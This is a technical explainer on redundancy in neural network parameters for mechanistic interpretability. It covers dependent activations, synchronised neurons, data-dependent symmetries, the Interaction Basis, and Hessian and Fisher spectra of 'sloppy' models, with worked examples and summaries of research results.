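In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq and colleagues describe three sources of redundancy relative to the training data, but don't claim the list is complete. One is linear dependence between the activations in a layer, and the two equal inputs are the simplest case.

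Let a layer have $d$ neurons with activations $h_1, \dots, h_d$, and let the next layer have $m$ neurons, where neuron $i$ receives $p_i = \sum_j W_{ij} h_j$. Suppose some constants $c_j$, not all zero, satisfy

$$\sum_j c_j h_j(x) = 0 \quad \text{for every } x \in \mathcal{D}.$$

Now pick any number $t_i$ and add $t_i c_j$ to each weight $W_{ij}$ of neuron $i$. The neuron then receives

$$\sum_j (W_{ij} + t_i c_j)\, h_j = p_i + t_i \sum_j c_j h_j = p_i,$$

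as before, so nothing later in the network changes either. Each of the $m$ receiving neurons has its own $t_i$, so one dependence gives $m$ redundant directions. If the activations span only $r$ of the $d$ dimensions, there are $d - r$ independent dependences and therefore

$$(d - r)\, m$$

redundant directions. With the two equal inputs, $d = 2$, $r = 1$ and $m = 1$, which leaves the single direction $(1, -1)$. In the small transformer from *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, each MLP layer receives 768 numbers and has 3,072 neurons, so every dimension missing from its input would add 3,072 redundant directions. Steps along these directions can be of any length and in any combination.

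The bias can be counted as a weight on an extra neuron that always outputs 1. If another neuron's activation is constant on the data, it is a multiple of that output, so one can shift weight between the neuron and the bias without changing the network's outputs on that data.

In real networks, activations are never exactly dependent, but they may vary very little in some direction. If the activations have a typical size $s$ along a direction, changing a weight on that direction by $\delta$ changes the next neuron's input by about $\delta s$. Ignoring how later layers amplify or damp this change, the behavioural loss is about $\delta^2 s^2$, which stays below a tolerance $\varepsilon$ when $\delta$ is below $\sqrt{\varepsilon}/s$. With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the weight can change by up to 0.01 when $s = 1$ and by up to 10 when $s = 0.001$. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest treating a direction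 as redundant when $s$ is below $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

### Combinations with no effect on the output

The effect of a weight on the network's $k$-th output $y_k$ is a product of two factors:

$$\frac{\partial y_k}{\partial W_{ij}} = \frac{\partial y_k}{\partial p_i}\; h_j .$$

The second factor is the activation, and the first is the gradient that training passes back to the layer, which measures how much the output depends on $p_i$, the input to neuron $i$. These gradients can be linearly dependent too. If the later layers use only the sum $p_1 + p_2$, raising the weights into $p_1$ and lowering the weights into $p_2$ by the same amounts doesn't change the output. In general, if constants $a_i$ satisfy $\sum_i a_i\, \partial y_k / \partial p_i = 0$ for every output and every data point, then adding $a_i t_j$ to each $W_{ij}$ leaves the outputs unchanged to first order. There is one free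 number $t_j$ for each sending neuron, so each dependence among the gradients gives $d$ directions, rather than the $m$ given by a dependence among the activations.

These directions are less reliable than those that come from dependent activations, because a gradient describes only very small steps. For $f(x) = (wx)^2$ at $w = 0$, the gradient with respect to $w$ is zero on every input, but moving to $w = 0.1$ changes the function from 0 to $0.01x^2$. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore warn that some of these directions may not be truly free.

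### Neurons that switch on together

Bushnaq and colleagues call two ReLU neurons in the same layer synchronised if their outputs are above zero for exactly the same data points. Both neurons are linear on those points and output zero on all others, so their nonlinearities do not distinguish them on this data.

For example, take

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$$

and data in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ always have the same sign. The network $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ gives the same outputs. When both inputs are positive, each formula gives $x_1 + x_2$, and when both are negative, each gives zero. On the unfamiliar input $(3, -1)$, the original outputs 3 and the replacement outputs 2.

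In general, let $W$ hold the incoming weights of $s$ synchronised neurons and $V$ their outgoing weights. On the data, the group contributes $VWx$ when it is on and nothing when it is off. Replacing $W$ by $CW$ and $V$ by $VC^{-1}$, for an invertible $s \times s$ matrix $C$, leaves this contribution unchanged if the neurons still switch on for the same data points. They do if no entry of $C$ is negative, because a sum of numbers with the same sign keeps that sign. The matrix has $s^2$ entries, so the group has up to $s^2$ redundant directions. Of these, $s$ are the ordinary rescalings that every ReLU neuron has. A synchronised pair therefore adds two directions, unless dependent activations already account for them.

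*Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks* (2025) describes the condition on $C$ geometrically. A finite data set divides parameter space into regions, and within one region each neuron is on for a fixed set of data points. The replacement by $C$ works as long as the parameters stay in their region.

This kind of redundancy matters for interpreting individual neurons. Where the completeness theorems apply, functionally equivalent networks contain the same neurons up to order, scale and sign, but networks that agree only on the data can contain different ones. In the example, one network has two working neurons that each detect a different input, and the other has a single neuron that responds to their sum. It is unclear how often this happens in practice. Bushnaq and colleagues do not expect exact synchronisation to be common in real models, and they propose a looser version in which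 two neurons may differ on a few data points, with a small increase in behavioural loss.

### Attention heads with matching patterns

In an attention layer, the attention weights $\alpha_n$ play the part of the on/off pattern. If two heads give the same weights to the same positions throughout the data, their joint contribution to the residual stream is

$$\sum_n \alpha_n \left( W_O^1 W_V^1 + W_O^2 W_V^2 \right) x_n = \sum_n \alpha_n \begin{pmatrix} W_O^1 & W_O^2 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} W_V^1 \\ W_V^2 \end{pmatrix} x_n .$$

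Two heads with matching attention patterns act like one head of twice the dimension. If each head has dimension $d$, any invertible $2d \times 2d$ matrix can be inserted, along with its inverse, between the stacked output and value matrices. This gives the pair $4d^2$ redundant directions, compared with a total of $2d^2$ for two heads with different patterns. The extra $2d^2$ directions number 32,768 for a head dimension of 128. No condition on signs is needed because there is no nonlinearity between values and outputs.

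Suppose two attention heads attend to the same positions on all the data considered, and one copies the subject of a sentence while the other copies its tense. A network in which each head copies a mixture of the two could produce the same outputs on this data. Which head copies which feature would then be a property of this particular parameter vector, and would affect the output only on text where the heads' attention patterns differ.

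### Symmetries found by a search

Zhao, Walters and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, study changes that depend explicitly on a batch of inputs. They define a data-dependent symmetry as a family of parameter changes that preserves the outputs on the batch and whose members can be combined and undone. One construction changes a neuron's incoming weights and lets other neurons make up the difference. With two sigmoid neurons and one input $x$, the network computes

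$$F = u_1\,\sigma(v_1 x) + u_2\,\sigma(v_2 x), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}} .$$

If a change to $v_2$ raises the second neuron's activation from $h_2$ to $h_2'$, the output at $x$ rises by $u_2 (h_2' - h_2)$. To cancel this rise, $u_1$ must fall by the same amount divided by the first neuron's activation.

If $x = 1$, $v_1 = v_2 = 0$ and $u_1 = u_2 = 1$, then $F = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1$. Raising $v_2$ to 1.10 increases the second neuron's activation to 0.75, and lowering $u_1$ to 0.5 brings the total back to 1. At $x = -1$, however, the original network still outputs 1 and the altered one outputs 0.5.

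To keep the layer's outputs unchanged on $k$ inputs, the construction needs $k$ compensating neurons whose activations on those inputs are linearly independent. A layer with $H$ neurons, $n$ inputs and $m$ outputs then has at least $(H - k)(m + n)$ redundant directions. For an MLP layer with 3,072 neurons between residual streams of width 768, preserving the outputs at 16 token positions leaves about 4.69 million redundant directions among 4.72 million weights. The construction stops working at 3,072 positions. Counting equations against unknowns still guarantees some redundancy below 6,144 positions, where the number of output values to preserve equals the number of weights. On a data set of billions of tokens, any redundancy has to come from regularities such as dependent activations.

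Zhao and colleagues also built a method that searches for such symmetries without using the formula. It trains a small network that takes in parameters and outputs altered ones. The training penalises altered parameters that change the outputs on the batch, changes that do not combine consistently, and solutions that barely move the parameters. They then ran each altered network on both the protected inputs and fresh ones:

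| Network | Protected inputs | Typical change in altered weights | Error on protected inputs | Error on fresh inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 1 | 12% | 0.004% | 11% |
| Sigmoid | 2 | 6% | 0.01% | 1.1% |
| Tanh | 24 | 1.5% | 0.08% | 0.36% |
| GELU | 24 | 1.5% | 0.09% | 0.55% |

Each error is the 95th percentile across the tested changes, expressed as a percentage of the network's typical output size. The gap between protected and fresh inputs is smallest for the networks with 24 protected inputs, but their weights also moved least, so the table does not separate the effect of the number of protected inputs from the effect of smaller weight changes.

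The same method worked in two pretrained language models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-1B. In Pythia-1B, the search altered the incoming weights of one MLP neuron and the outgoing weights of 16 others in a way meant to preserve the model's outputs on a fixed 16-token passage. The altered weights changed by about 0.07%. A random change of similar size disturbed the model's scores on the passage about 129 times as much as the learned change did, compared with about 3.5 times as much in Pythia-160M. In Pythia-1B, the learned change caused an error about 15 times as large on text from other articles as on the fixed passage.

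These results show that data-dependent symmetries exist in pretrained transformers, but they don't measure how much redundancy such models have on their training data. With only 16 protected positions, there are enough weights to guarantee that suitable changes exist. Solving for the compensating weights directly worked slightly better than the learned method in both models. The learned method is likely to be more useful for architectures where nobody has yet derived a formula.

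### Unfamiliar inputs and weight decay

Anyone who wants to predict a network's behaviour on new inputs from its weights has a reason not to discard data-relative redundancy. The weights $(1, 1)$ and $(101, -99)$ give the same outputs on the data but different outputs on $(1, 0)$. Discarding the difference as noise therefore loses the information that testing on the data could not supply.

Bushnaq and colleagues raise this objection themselves and answer it with weight decay, a common part of training that shrinks all weights slightly at every step. If a direction has no effect on the training outputs, the data exert no pull along it, and the shrinking goes unopposed. One can write

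$$(101, -99) = (1, 1) + 100 \cdot (1, -1).$$

Fitting the data fixes the first part, while weight decay shrinks the 100 towards zero. The weights end at $(1, 1)$, which has the smallest sum of squares of any pair that adds up to 2. This does not depend on the choice of coordinates, because rotating the weights leaves the sum of their squares unchanged. On unfamiliar inputs, the output then depends only on the part of the input that resembles the training data. The input $(1, 0)$ is half of $(1, 1)$ plus half of $(1, -1)$. The $(1, -1)$ part has no effect, so the output is 1, half the output for $(1, 1)$.

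Bushnaq and colleagues offer this as an argument and report no experiment on it. It is convincing for dependent activations after long training, but weight decay is slow. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, a common form of weight decay shrinks an unused weight by 0.003% per step, so halving the weight takes about 23,000 steps. Directions that affect the outputs only slightly also need not end up near zero, because they settle where the small gradient from the data balances the decay.

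Synchronised neurons may have no unused weight to remove. The network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ has a sum of squared weights of 4, while $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ has a sum of 3, or about 2.8 after the best rescaling. Weight decay therefore favours the single neuron, but this neuron still responds to unfamiliar inputs. On $(3, -1)$ it outputs 2 where the two-neuron network outputs 3, and the data don't determine which is right. When weight decay does make a network insensitive to a new direction, this is desirable only if the direction carries nothing important.

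The most serious limit of this reply is that weight decay removes what the network did not use during training, whereas a researcher usually studies a much smaller sample. Weights that a model uses only for French may look redundant on a sample of English prose, and so may weights that respond to a rare trigger phrase. The network used these weights during training, so weight decay is unlikely to have removed them. The reply therefore works only to the extent that the researcher's inputs cover the training data.

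### The Interaction Basis

If much of a network's description is redundant on the data, it may help to use coordinates that leave the redundancy out. Bushnaq and colleagues propose such coordinates, called the Interaction Basis. They describe a layer's activations by their components along a new set of directions instead of neuron by neuron. Two matrices determine these directions. The matrix $G$, the average of $h h^\top$ over the data, where $h$ is the vector of the layer's activations, shows which directions the activations vary in. The matrix $M$, the average of $J^\top J$, where $J$ holds the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to those activations, shows which directions affect the outputs.

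The calculation has two stages:

1. Rotate the activations so that the coordinates follow the eigenvectors of $G$, drop the directions with eigenvalue zero, and rescale the rest to equal size.
2. Recompute $M$ in these coordinates, rotate to its eigenvectors, drop the directions with eigenvalue zero, and rescale the rest according to their effect on the outputs.

The first stage rescales the activations to the same size in every direction, so the second rotation cannot make them correlated again.

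For the two equal inputs, $G$ has a zero eigenvalue in the direction $(1, -1)$. The first stage drops that direction and keeps the coordinate $z = (x_1 + x_2)/\sqrt{2}$. Before rescaling, both $(1, 1)$ and $(101, -99)$ become the single weight $\sqrt{2}$ on $z$, so the two parameter vectors now have the same description. More generally, if we apply any invertible linear transformation to a layer's activations and undo it in the next weight matrix, the final coordinates stay the same up to sign. This requires that $M$ have no repeated eigenvalues in the rescaled coordinates.

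The method covers dependent activations and dependent gradients, but not synchronised neurons. It also assumes, for simplicity, that activations and gradients vary independently of each other and that one can treat each layer separately. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that these are strong assumptions.

### Tests on toy networks and language models

Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, tested a less compute-intensive variant that measures each direction's effect on the next layer instead of on the final output. The two versions gave similar results in the two models where they tried both. They compared the method with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the activations vary most. PCA resembles the first stage of the method, so the comparison mainly shows what the gradients add.

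They drew each network as a graph, with the new directions as nodes and edges weighted by how strongly the directions influence one another. Then they deleted the weakest edges until performance fell below a threshold. The fewer edges a network needs, the easier it should be to trace what it does.

In toy networks, the new basis improved on PCA in some respects but not all. The networks were five one-layer transformers that had learned to add two numbers modulo 113, a task whose solution researchers already understand well. In the middle layer, PCA kept about 14 directions across the five networks that seemed to have no effect later in the network, while the new basis kept 3. The new basis also needed fewer edges across the attention layer in all five networks, but across the MLP layer in only three. Its directions were no more likely than PCA's to cleanly represent a single component of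 the known algorithm.

In five small image classifiers, the new basis needed fewer edges in every layer. In the example the researchers examined most closely, 25 edges between each pair of layers were enough. The new basis also isolated a single direction in each layer that separated animals from vehicles, whereas PCA spread the distinction over several. When the researchers set this direction to the average value for the correct category, accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. Some gain is unsurprising because this gave the network part of the answer, but the result does suggest that later layers use the direction to distinguish animals from vehicles. The classifiers were poor, only somewhat better than a simple linear model on raw pixels.

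The method did not reach its goal on language models. In GPT-2 small, an 85-million-parameter model, the first four directions tracked a token's position in the text, and PCA found much the same ones. Most other directions had no clear meaning. One responded most strongly to the word "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card, but this did not explain its behaviour on other text. In both the new basis and the PCA basis, the researchers could delete 80% to 95% of the edges before the loss rose by 0.1, which they describe as a relatively large increase. The new basis needed somewhat fewer edges than PCA in some layers of GPT-2 small, and consistently fewer in the attention and MLP layers of a much smaller model, TinyStories-1M. It did not reveal separate modules in either model.

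Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that the negative result comes from a wrong assumption about how language models represent information. The new basis can have at most as many directions as the layer has dimensions, but a model may represent many more features than that in superposition, as overlapping directions of which only a few are active at once. If so, no basis of this size could give each feature its own coordinate. The implementation may also have removed little redundancy. By default, it drops a direction only if its variation is below $10^{-15}$, and few directions in a language model are likely to vary so little. The negative result is therefore stronger evidence against this choice of coordinates than against the idea that redundancy makes weights hard to read.

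## Directions the model is sensitive to and directions it is not

A direction in parameter space is exactly redundant only if moving the parameters along it leaves the network's outputs unchanged. In a trained network, moving the parameters in any direction usually changes the outputs at least slightly. Researchers therefore measure how sensitive the outputs are to each direction by how steeply the behavioural loss rises as the parameters move away from their trained values.

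### The curvature of the behavioural loss

At the original vector $\theta^*$ the behavioural loss is zero, its lowest possible value, so its slope is zero in every direction. For a small change $\delta$, the first term that matters is therefore quadratic:

$$L_B(\theta^* + \delta) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta, \qquad H_{ij} = \frac{\partial^2 L_B}{\partial\theta_i\,\partial\theta_j}.$$

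The matrix $H$ is the Hessian of the behavioural loss. It is symmetric, so it has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors. If $\delta$ moves a distance $c_i$ along the $i$-th eigenvector, the loss is $\frac12\sum_i \lambda_i c_i^2$, where the eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the curvature in that direction. To keep the loss below a limit $\varepsilon$ while moving along a single eigenvector, the step can be at most

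$$|c_i| = \sqrt{2\varepsilon/\lambda_i}.$$

Suppose a network has two parameters, its loss has curvatures of 100 and 0.0001 in two perpendicular directions, and the loss may rise by at most 0.005. The parameters can then move by up to $\sqrt{0.01/100} = 0.01$ in the first direction and $\sqrt{0.01/0.0001} = 10$ in the second. The permitted settings form an ellipse a thousand times as long as it is wide.

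The eigenvectors usually combine many weights. Suppose that in this example the sensitive direction is $(1, 1)$ and the insensitive one is $(1, -1)$. Raising one weight by 7 and lowering the other by 7 then gives a loss of 0.0049, which is within the limit. But the curvature along either weight alone is about 50, so the loss passes the limit after a step of about 0.014. Someone who tests the weights one at a time would therefore wrongly conclude that both must be set precisely.

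The Hessian also has a simple form. Let $J_x$ be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs on input $x$ with respect to all the parameters. A small step $\delta$ changes the outputs by about $J_x\delta$, so

$$H = \frac{2}{n}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}} J_x^\top J_x .$$

*Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (Matveev, Esser and colleagues, 2026) derives this result with a loss half as large, which removes the factor of 2. The curvature is never negative, and it is zero only in directions where $J_x\delta = 0$ on every input considered. Rescaling a ReLU neuron with incoming weights $w$, bias $b$ and outgoing weights $v$ gives one such direction, $(w, b, -v)$, which has eigenvalue zero. The Hessian does not show that neurons can be reordered, because the reordered copies lie too far from the current weights. A zero eigenvalue rules out only second-order change, so the loss may still rise with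 the fourth power of the step.

The number of nonzero eigenvalues cannot exceed the number of output values compared. Matveev and colleagues measured a network with 152,970 parameters on 10,000 images with ten outputs each, which gives 100,000 output values. At least 52,970 of the network's directions must therefore have zero curvature on those images, whatever the network has learned.

Many papers report the Hessian of the training loss, which can be misleading here. Ersoy, Ladewig and Wiesner (2026), in *Informative Fisher Modes in Neural Networks*, show that a penalty on the size of the weights adds curvature in directions that have no effect on the outputs. For $f(x) = abx$, let the training loss be

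$$(ab-1)^2 + \beta(a^2+b^2).$$

Its minimum with positive weights is at $a = b = \sqrt{1-\beta}$, where the curvature in the direction $(1,-1)$ is $4\beta$, or 0.04 when $\beta = 0.01$. This curvature comes entirely from the penalty. The behavioural loss has none in this direction, because raising $a$ and lowering $b$ by the same amount leaves their product unchanged to first order.

### The Fisher information matrix

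For a model that outputs probabilities, the natural behavioural loss is the KL divergence, and its Hessian at the original parameters is the Fisher information matrix:

$$F(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y\mid x)\;\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y\mid x)^\top\Big].$$

The gradient inside the brackets measures how the log-probability of output $y$ changes with each parameter. The matrix $F$ averages the outer product of this gradient with itself over inputs and over outputs drawn from the model's own probabilities. For a small parameter change $\delta$, the average KL divergence between the original and the changed model is about $\frac12\delta^\top F\delta$.

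In the simplest case, a model chooses between two tokens and its only parameter is the difference between their scores. If the first token has probability $p$, the Fisher information is $p(1-p)$. At $p = 0.5$ it is 0.25, and at $p = 0.99$ it is about 0.0099. The same small change in the score therefore produces about 25 times as much KL divergence when the model is undecided as when it is nearly certain. A squared error on the scores would be the same in both cases.

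Matveev and colleagues show that their behavioural Hessian is exactly the Fisher matrix of a model whose outputs carry Gaussian noise of unit variance. The literature has several similar matrices, but they coincide only in special models, according to *Loss-Parameterized Fisher Width Along Learning Trajectories* (2026). A common substitute for the Fisher matrix, the empirical Fisher matrix, uses the correct answers from the data instead of outputs drawn from the model, so its spectrum may not describe the model's sensitivity.

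For a transformer with 67 million parameters, $F$ has about 4.5 quadrillion entries, too many to store. Researchers either compute only the leading eigenvectors, which requires multiplying the matrix by vectors without storing it, or use approximations such as K-FAC, which represents each layer with two much smaller matrices. For small samples, they can also use $JJ^\top$, where $J$ stacks the derivatives for all inputs. This matrix has the same nonzero eigenvalues as $J^\top J$ but only as many rows as there are output values.

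### Sloppy models in biology

The study of such spectra began outside machine learning, with models of chemical reactions in cells. These models have dozens of unknown rate constants, which researchers adjust until the model fits measurements of the whole system. *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models* (Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues, 2007) starts from the observation that fitting one such model, of how cells respond to growth factors, gave well-constrained predictions but left the individual parameters very uncertain. The paper then examines seventeen models from the literature. According to *Cause and Cure of Sloppiness in Ordinary Differential Equation Models* (2014), sixteen of them had eigenvalues spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, down to about a millionth of the largest.

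Physicists call such models sloppy. They call the sensitive directions stiff and the insensitive ones sloppy too. Transtrum, Machta and colleagues (2015), in *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond*, use a sum of decaying exponentials to explain where the pattern comes from:

$$y(t) = e^{-\theta_1 t} + e^{-\theta_2 t}.$$

We observe only the sum of the two exponentials, so a change in one rate can compensate for a change in the other. With rates of 1 and 1.2, raising both by 0.1 changes the curve by up to 0.064, while moving both to 1.1, a step of the same length, changes it by at most 0.0045. With more exponentials, there are more ways to compensate. If we rank the combinations of rates by how much they affect the curve, each one changes the curve less than the one before by a roughly constant factor.

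The spectrum therefore has no gap separating the parameters that matter from the rest. If the eigenvalues run 1, 0.1, 0.01 and so on, any cutoff is a choice about how much error to accept. The definition of a sloppy model is also imprecise. *Cause and Cure of Sloppiness* uses "non-sloppy" only for spectra that span at most three orders of magnitude, but notes that the earlier literature gives no precise threshold.

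A small eigenvalue differs from a zero one because enough precise data can still make it possible to estimate a parameter that has only a slight effect, hence the title of *Sloppy models can be identifiable* (2014). The spectrum also depends on the experiment. According to a preprint of the 2007 paper *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology*, experiments that isolate and measure each parameter separately would not produce a sloppy spectrum.

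According to the same preprint, measuring parameters directly is an inefficient way to pin down a sloppy model's predictions. In the two-weight example, suppose someone knows each weight to within 0.1. If both are too high by 0.1, the error lies along the stiff direction and the loss is 1, 200 times the permitted limit. Knowing the sum of the weights precisely would be far more useful than knowing each weight fairly well. The same applies to a researcher who summarises a network by describing its weights one by one.

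### The model's predictions as a ribbon

The eigenvalues describe the model only near one parameter vector. To describe the whole model, Transtrum and colleagues consider every set of predictions it can make. If the model predicts a quantity at $M$ moments in time, each parameter vector gives $M$ numbers, which are the coordinates of one point in an $M$-dimensional space. As the parameters vary, these points trace out a surface called the model manifold.

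In sloppy models this surface has edges, because many parameters can go to zero or infinity without making the predictions infinite. Its widths in successive directions shrink by a roughly constant factor. Transtrum and colleagues call the model manifold a hyperribbon because, like an ordinary ribbon, it is long in one direction, much narrower in a second and very thin in a third, but it keeps narrowing through many more dimensions.

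The predictions form this shape because the model is smooth. Fixing a smooth model's predictions at a few points leaves them little room to vary in between. *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (Mao, Griniasty et al., 2025) gives a version of this argument using power series. If a model's output for $x$ between −1 and 1 is a sum of terms $\varphi_k x^k$, and smoothness limits $\varphi_k$ to at most $cR^{-k}$ with $R > 1$, then each coefficient has a smaller range than the one before. With $R = 2$, the tenth can vary only 1/512 as much as the first. However many parameters the model has, changing them can only move its predictions within this thin shape.

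A model can make reliable predictions even when its parameters are uncertain, because a new prediction is well constrained if it depends on the same stiff parameter combinations as the data already fitted. Predictions that depend on combinations to which those data were insensitive are poorly constrained.

### Spectra of neural networks

Karakida, Akaho and Amari (2019), in *Pathological spectra of the Fisher information metric and its variants*, analysed wide networks with random weights and found that a few Fisher eigenvalues are very large while the rest are much smaller. Even before training, then, the output of such a network is extremely sensitive to weight changes in a few directions and barely changes in the others.

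Training changes the rest of the spectrum. In *Optimization and variability can coexist*, Bauer, Bialek and colleagues (2025) followed an image classifier with about 270,000 parameters until it sorted all its training images correctly into ten classes. They estimated the Fisher spectrum from 1,500 images. The trained network had about ten stiff directions, matching the number of classes. Below them, the eigenvalues formed a long tail, spread almost evenly on a logarithmic scale across many thousands of dimensions. During training, moderate eigenvalues became rarer and very small ones more common.

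The labels were then shuffled so that they no longer had any relation to the images. The network still learned to fit all of them, but the spectrum moved the other way, with more moderate and large eigenvalues and fewer of the very smallest. Memorising arbitrary labels apparently leaves fewer insensitive directions than learning real categories. The architecture and the images were the same in both cases, so neither can fully explain the tail.

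Another of their examples shows the difference between graded and exact redundancy. In a linear network of 100 neurons with recurrent connections, there are 10,000 connection strengths but only about 100 eigenvalues clearly above zero, because changes to the readout weights can compensate for most changes to the connections. Those 100 eigenvalues still span roughly five orders of magnitude, so the model would remain sloppy even if all the exact redundancy were removed.

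#### The influence of the data

Mao and colleagues ask why neural networks should be sloppy. The smoothness argument does not apply, because a large network can fit even random labels, so its model manifold fills the whole space of possible predictions. Yet trained networks use little of that space. In the experiments behind their paper, researchers recorded the predictions of many image classifiers throughout training. The classifiers differed in architecture and training method, and ranged in size from 0.6 to 50 million weights. By a measure based on pairwise distances, two dimensions captured 71% of the differences between these sets of predictions, and 50 captured 98%.

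Their explanation is that the data are sloppy. For each kind of data they examined (images, text and bird sounds), they computed the correlation matrix of the inputs and found eigenvalues spread nearly evenly over a very wide logarithmic range. In a linear model, this spectrum passes straight to the parameters. If $f(x) = w\cdot x$, the derivative of the output with respect to the weights is $x$ itself, so

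$$H = \frac{2}{n}\sum_{x} x\,x^\top .$$

The Hessian of the behavioural loss is, up to a constant, the correlation matrix of the data, so changing the weights affects this loss least in the directions in which the inputs vary least.

The same eigenvalues control how fast a linear model learns. Each step of gradient descent with step size $\alpha$ multiplies the error along eigenvector $i$ by $1 - \alpha\lambda_i$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, an error along a direction with $\lambda = 1$ halves at every step, while one along a direction with $\lambda = 0.001$ takes about 1,400 steps to halve. Mao and colleagues assumed that the eigenvalues decay geometrically and derived bounds on how many dimensions the predictions explore over many training runs. That number depends on the decay rate, the number of training steps, and the size of the target weights relative to the random initial ones. When the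 initial weights are small, the predictions vary mostly along a few dimensions for most decay rates and training times. When the initial weights are large, training is long, and the eigenvalues decay slowly, differences between the random starting points spread the predictions over many more dimensions.

These theorems cover linear models and kernel methods, which learn by the same linear dynamics. For deep networks the evidence is indirect. Linear models trained on the same images trace out a similar ribbon, and dimensions computed from linear models alone describe the deep networks' predictions nearly as well. Mao and colleagues also cite earlier work that relates the spectrum of the inputs to the Hessian and Fisher spectra of deep networks. The shuffled-label experiment by Bauer and colleagues shows that the explanation must include the task as well as the inputs.

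Ersoy and colleagues analyse this second influence in linear networks. They build up a task one requirement at a time, where each requirement fixes how strongly one input pattern should drive one output pattern. At an exact solution, each independent requirement adds one direction with positive Fisher information and removes one degree of freedom, so the number of sensitive directions equals the number of independent requirements. The freedom to trade off weights between layers remains throughout.

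#### Width and redundancy

A controlled experiment with nonlinear networks gave similar but less clean results. Matveev and colleagues generated data with a "teacher", a ReLU network with ten hidden neurons, and trained "students" with 3 to 20 hidden neurons to imitate it. For each student, they computed the eigenvectors of the behavioural Hessian, kept only the part of the parameter vector along the $k$ leading ones, and found the smallest $k$ at which the reduced network reached a given accuracy. Each added neuron raised this number by 10.8 up to the teacher's width, but by only 1.7 beyond it, although each neuron added 21 parameters.

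The number levelled off with width at moderate tolerances. At strict tolerances it kept growing, because many directions of small but nonzero curvature began to matter, as expected from a spectrum without a gap. In classifiers of handwritten digits, the number grew roughly in proportion to the network's size throughout, so the levelling off does not happen in all networks.

In the same experiment, three standard pruning methods, which delete weights or neurons judged unimportant, had to keep more and more parameters as the students grew wider than the teacher. Matveev and colleagues suggest that the redundant directions mix parameters from all the neurons, so few weights or neurons can be removed individually. But part of the increase arose because the remaining neurons' weights weren't adjusted to compensate for the deletions. When the researchers recalculated the output weights after each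 deletion, neuron removal no longer had to keep more parameters as width increased.

Networks with the same behaviour can differ in their curvature as well as in their weights. In *Functional Equivalence and Geometric Diversity in Neural Network Approximations*, S A and Jagadeesan (2026) trained many small networks to approximate elementary mathematical functions, with and without noise in the data. They found large groups of networks that were functionally indistinguishable but geometrically diverse, as measured by the Hessian's eigenvalues and by effective rank, which measures how many dimensions of parameter space matter. The effective rank was consistently low. These functions are far simpler than language, but the result raises the question of how much an eigenvalue reveals about the function a network computes.

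### The same function with different curvature

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) show that curvature can change while the function stays the same. They were challenging the popular hypothesis that networks perform better on new data when training ends in a flat region of the loss, but their argument applies to any use of curvature to measure what matters in a network.

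The toy function is enough to show it. For $f(x) = abx$ with behavioural loss $(ab-1)^2$, the Hessian at any point where $ab = 1$ is

$$H = 2\begin{pmatrix} b^2 & ab \\ ab & a^2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \lambda_{\max} = 2(a^2+b^2), \qquad \lambda_{\min} = 0 .$$

The top curvature is 4 at $(1,1)$, about 200 at $(10, 0.1)$, and about 20,000 at $(100, 0.01)$, though all three parameter settings compute $f(x) = x$. With a permitted loss of 0.005, the parameters can move 0.05 along the sensitive direction at $(1,1)$ but only 0.007 at $(10, 0.1)$.

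Dinh and colleagues prove the same for networks with a hidden ReLU layer. Rescaling the layer by a factor $\alpha$ divides the Hessian entries for the incoming weights by $\alpha^2$ and multiplies those for the outgoing weights by $\alpha^2$. At any minimum where the Hessian is not zero, a suitable $\alpha$ makes its largest eigenvalue arbitrarily large.

The size of the whole low-loss region is no better than curvature as a measure of flatness. In the toy example, a loss below 0.005 means that $ab$ lies between about 0.93 and 1.07. The strip between these two curves gets thinner as $a$ grows, but it never ends, and its area is infinite. Dinh and colleagues show that the low-loss region is also infinitely large around every minimum of such a ReLU network that has nonzero weights in both layers, so by this measure all of these minima are equally flat.

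Changing a parameter's units has a similar effect. Transtrum and colleagues point out that expressing a rate constant in kilohertz instead of hertz multiplies its row and column of the Fisher matrix by 1,000 and changes the eigenvalues, although the model's predictions stay the same. If the Fisher matrix has no zero eigenvalues, a suitable linear change of parameters can turn it into any positive definite matrix of the same size.

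### Distance between output distributions

The standard reply is to measure a step by how far it moves the model's output distribution rather than its parameters. The squared Fisher length of a small step $\delta$ is $\delta^\top F\delta$. At $(1,1)$, raising $a$ by 0.01 gives the product 1.01. At $(10, 0.1)$, raising $a$ by 0.1 gives the same product. The second step is ten times as long in parameter space, but both steps change the output equally, so they have the same Fisher length. Adding up the Fisher lengths of small steps along the shortest path between two output distributions gives the Fisher–Rao distance. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) states that the KL divergence is half the square of this distance when the distance is small.

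A good reason to prefer the Fisher measure to others is that it is unaffected by changes that add no information about the model's parameters. For example, if we split a token into two variants and toss a coin to decide which one appears, the distance between two models should stay the same. Chentsov proved that the Fisher measure is the only one, up to a constant factor, that is unaffected by every change of this kind.

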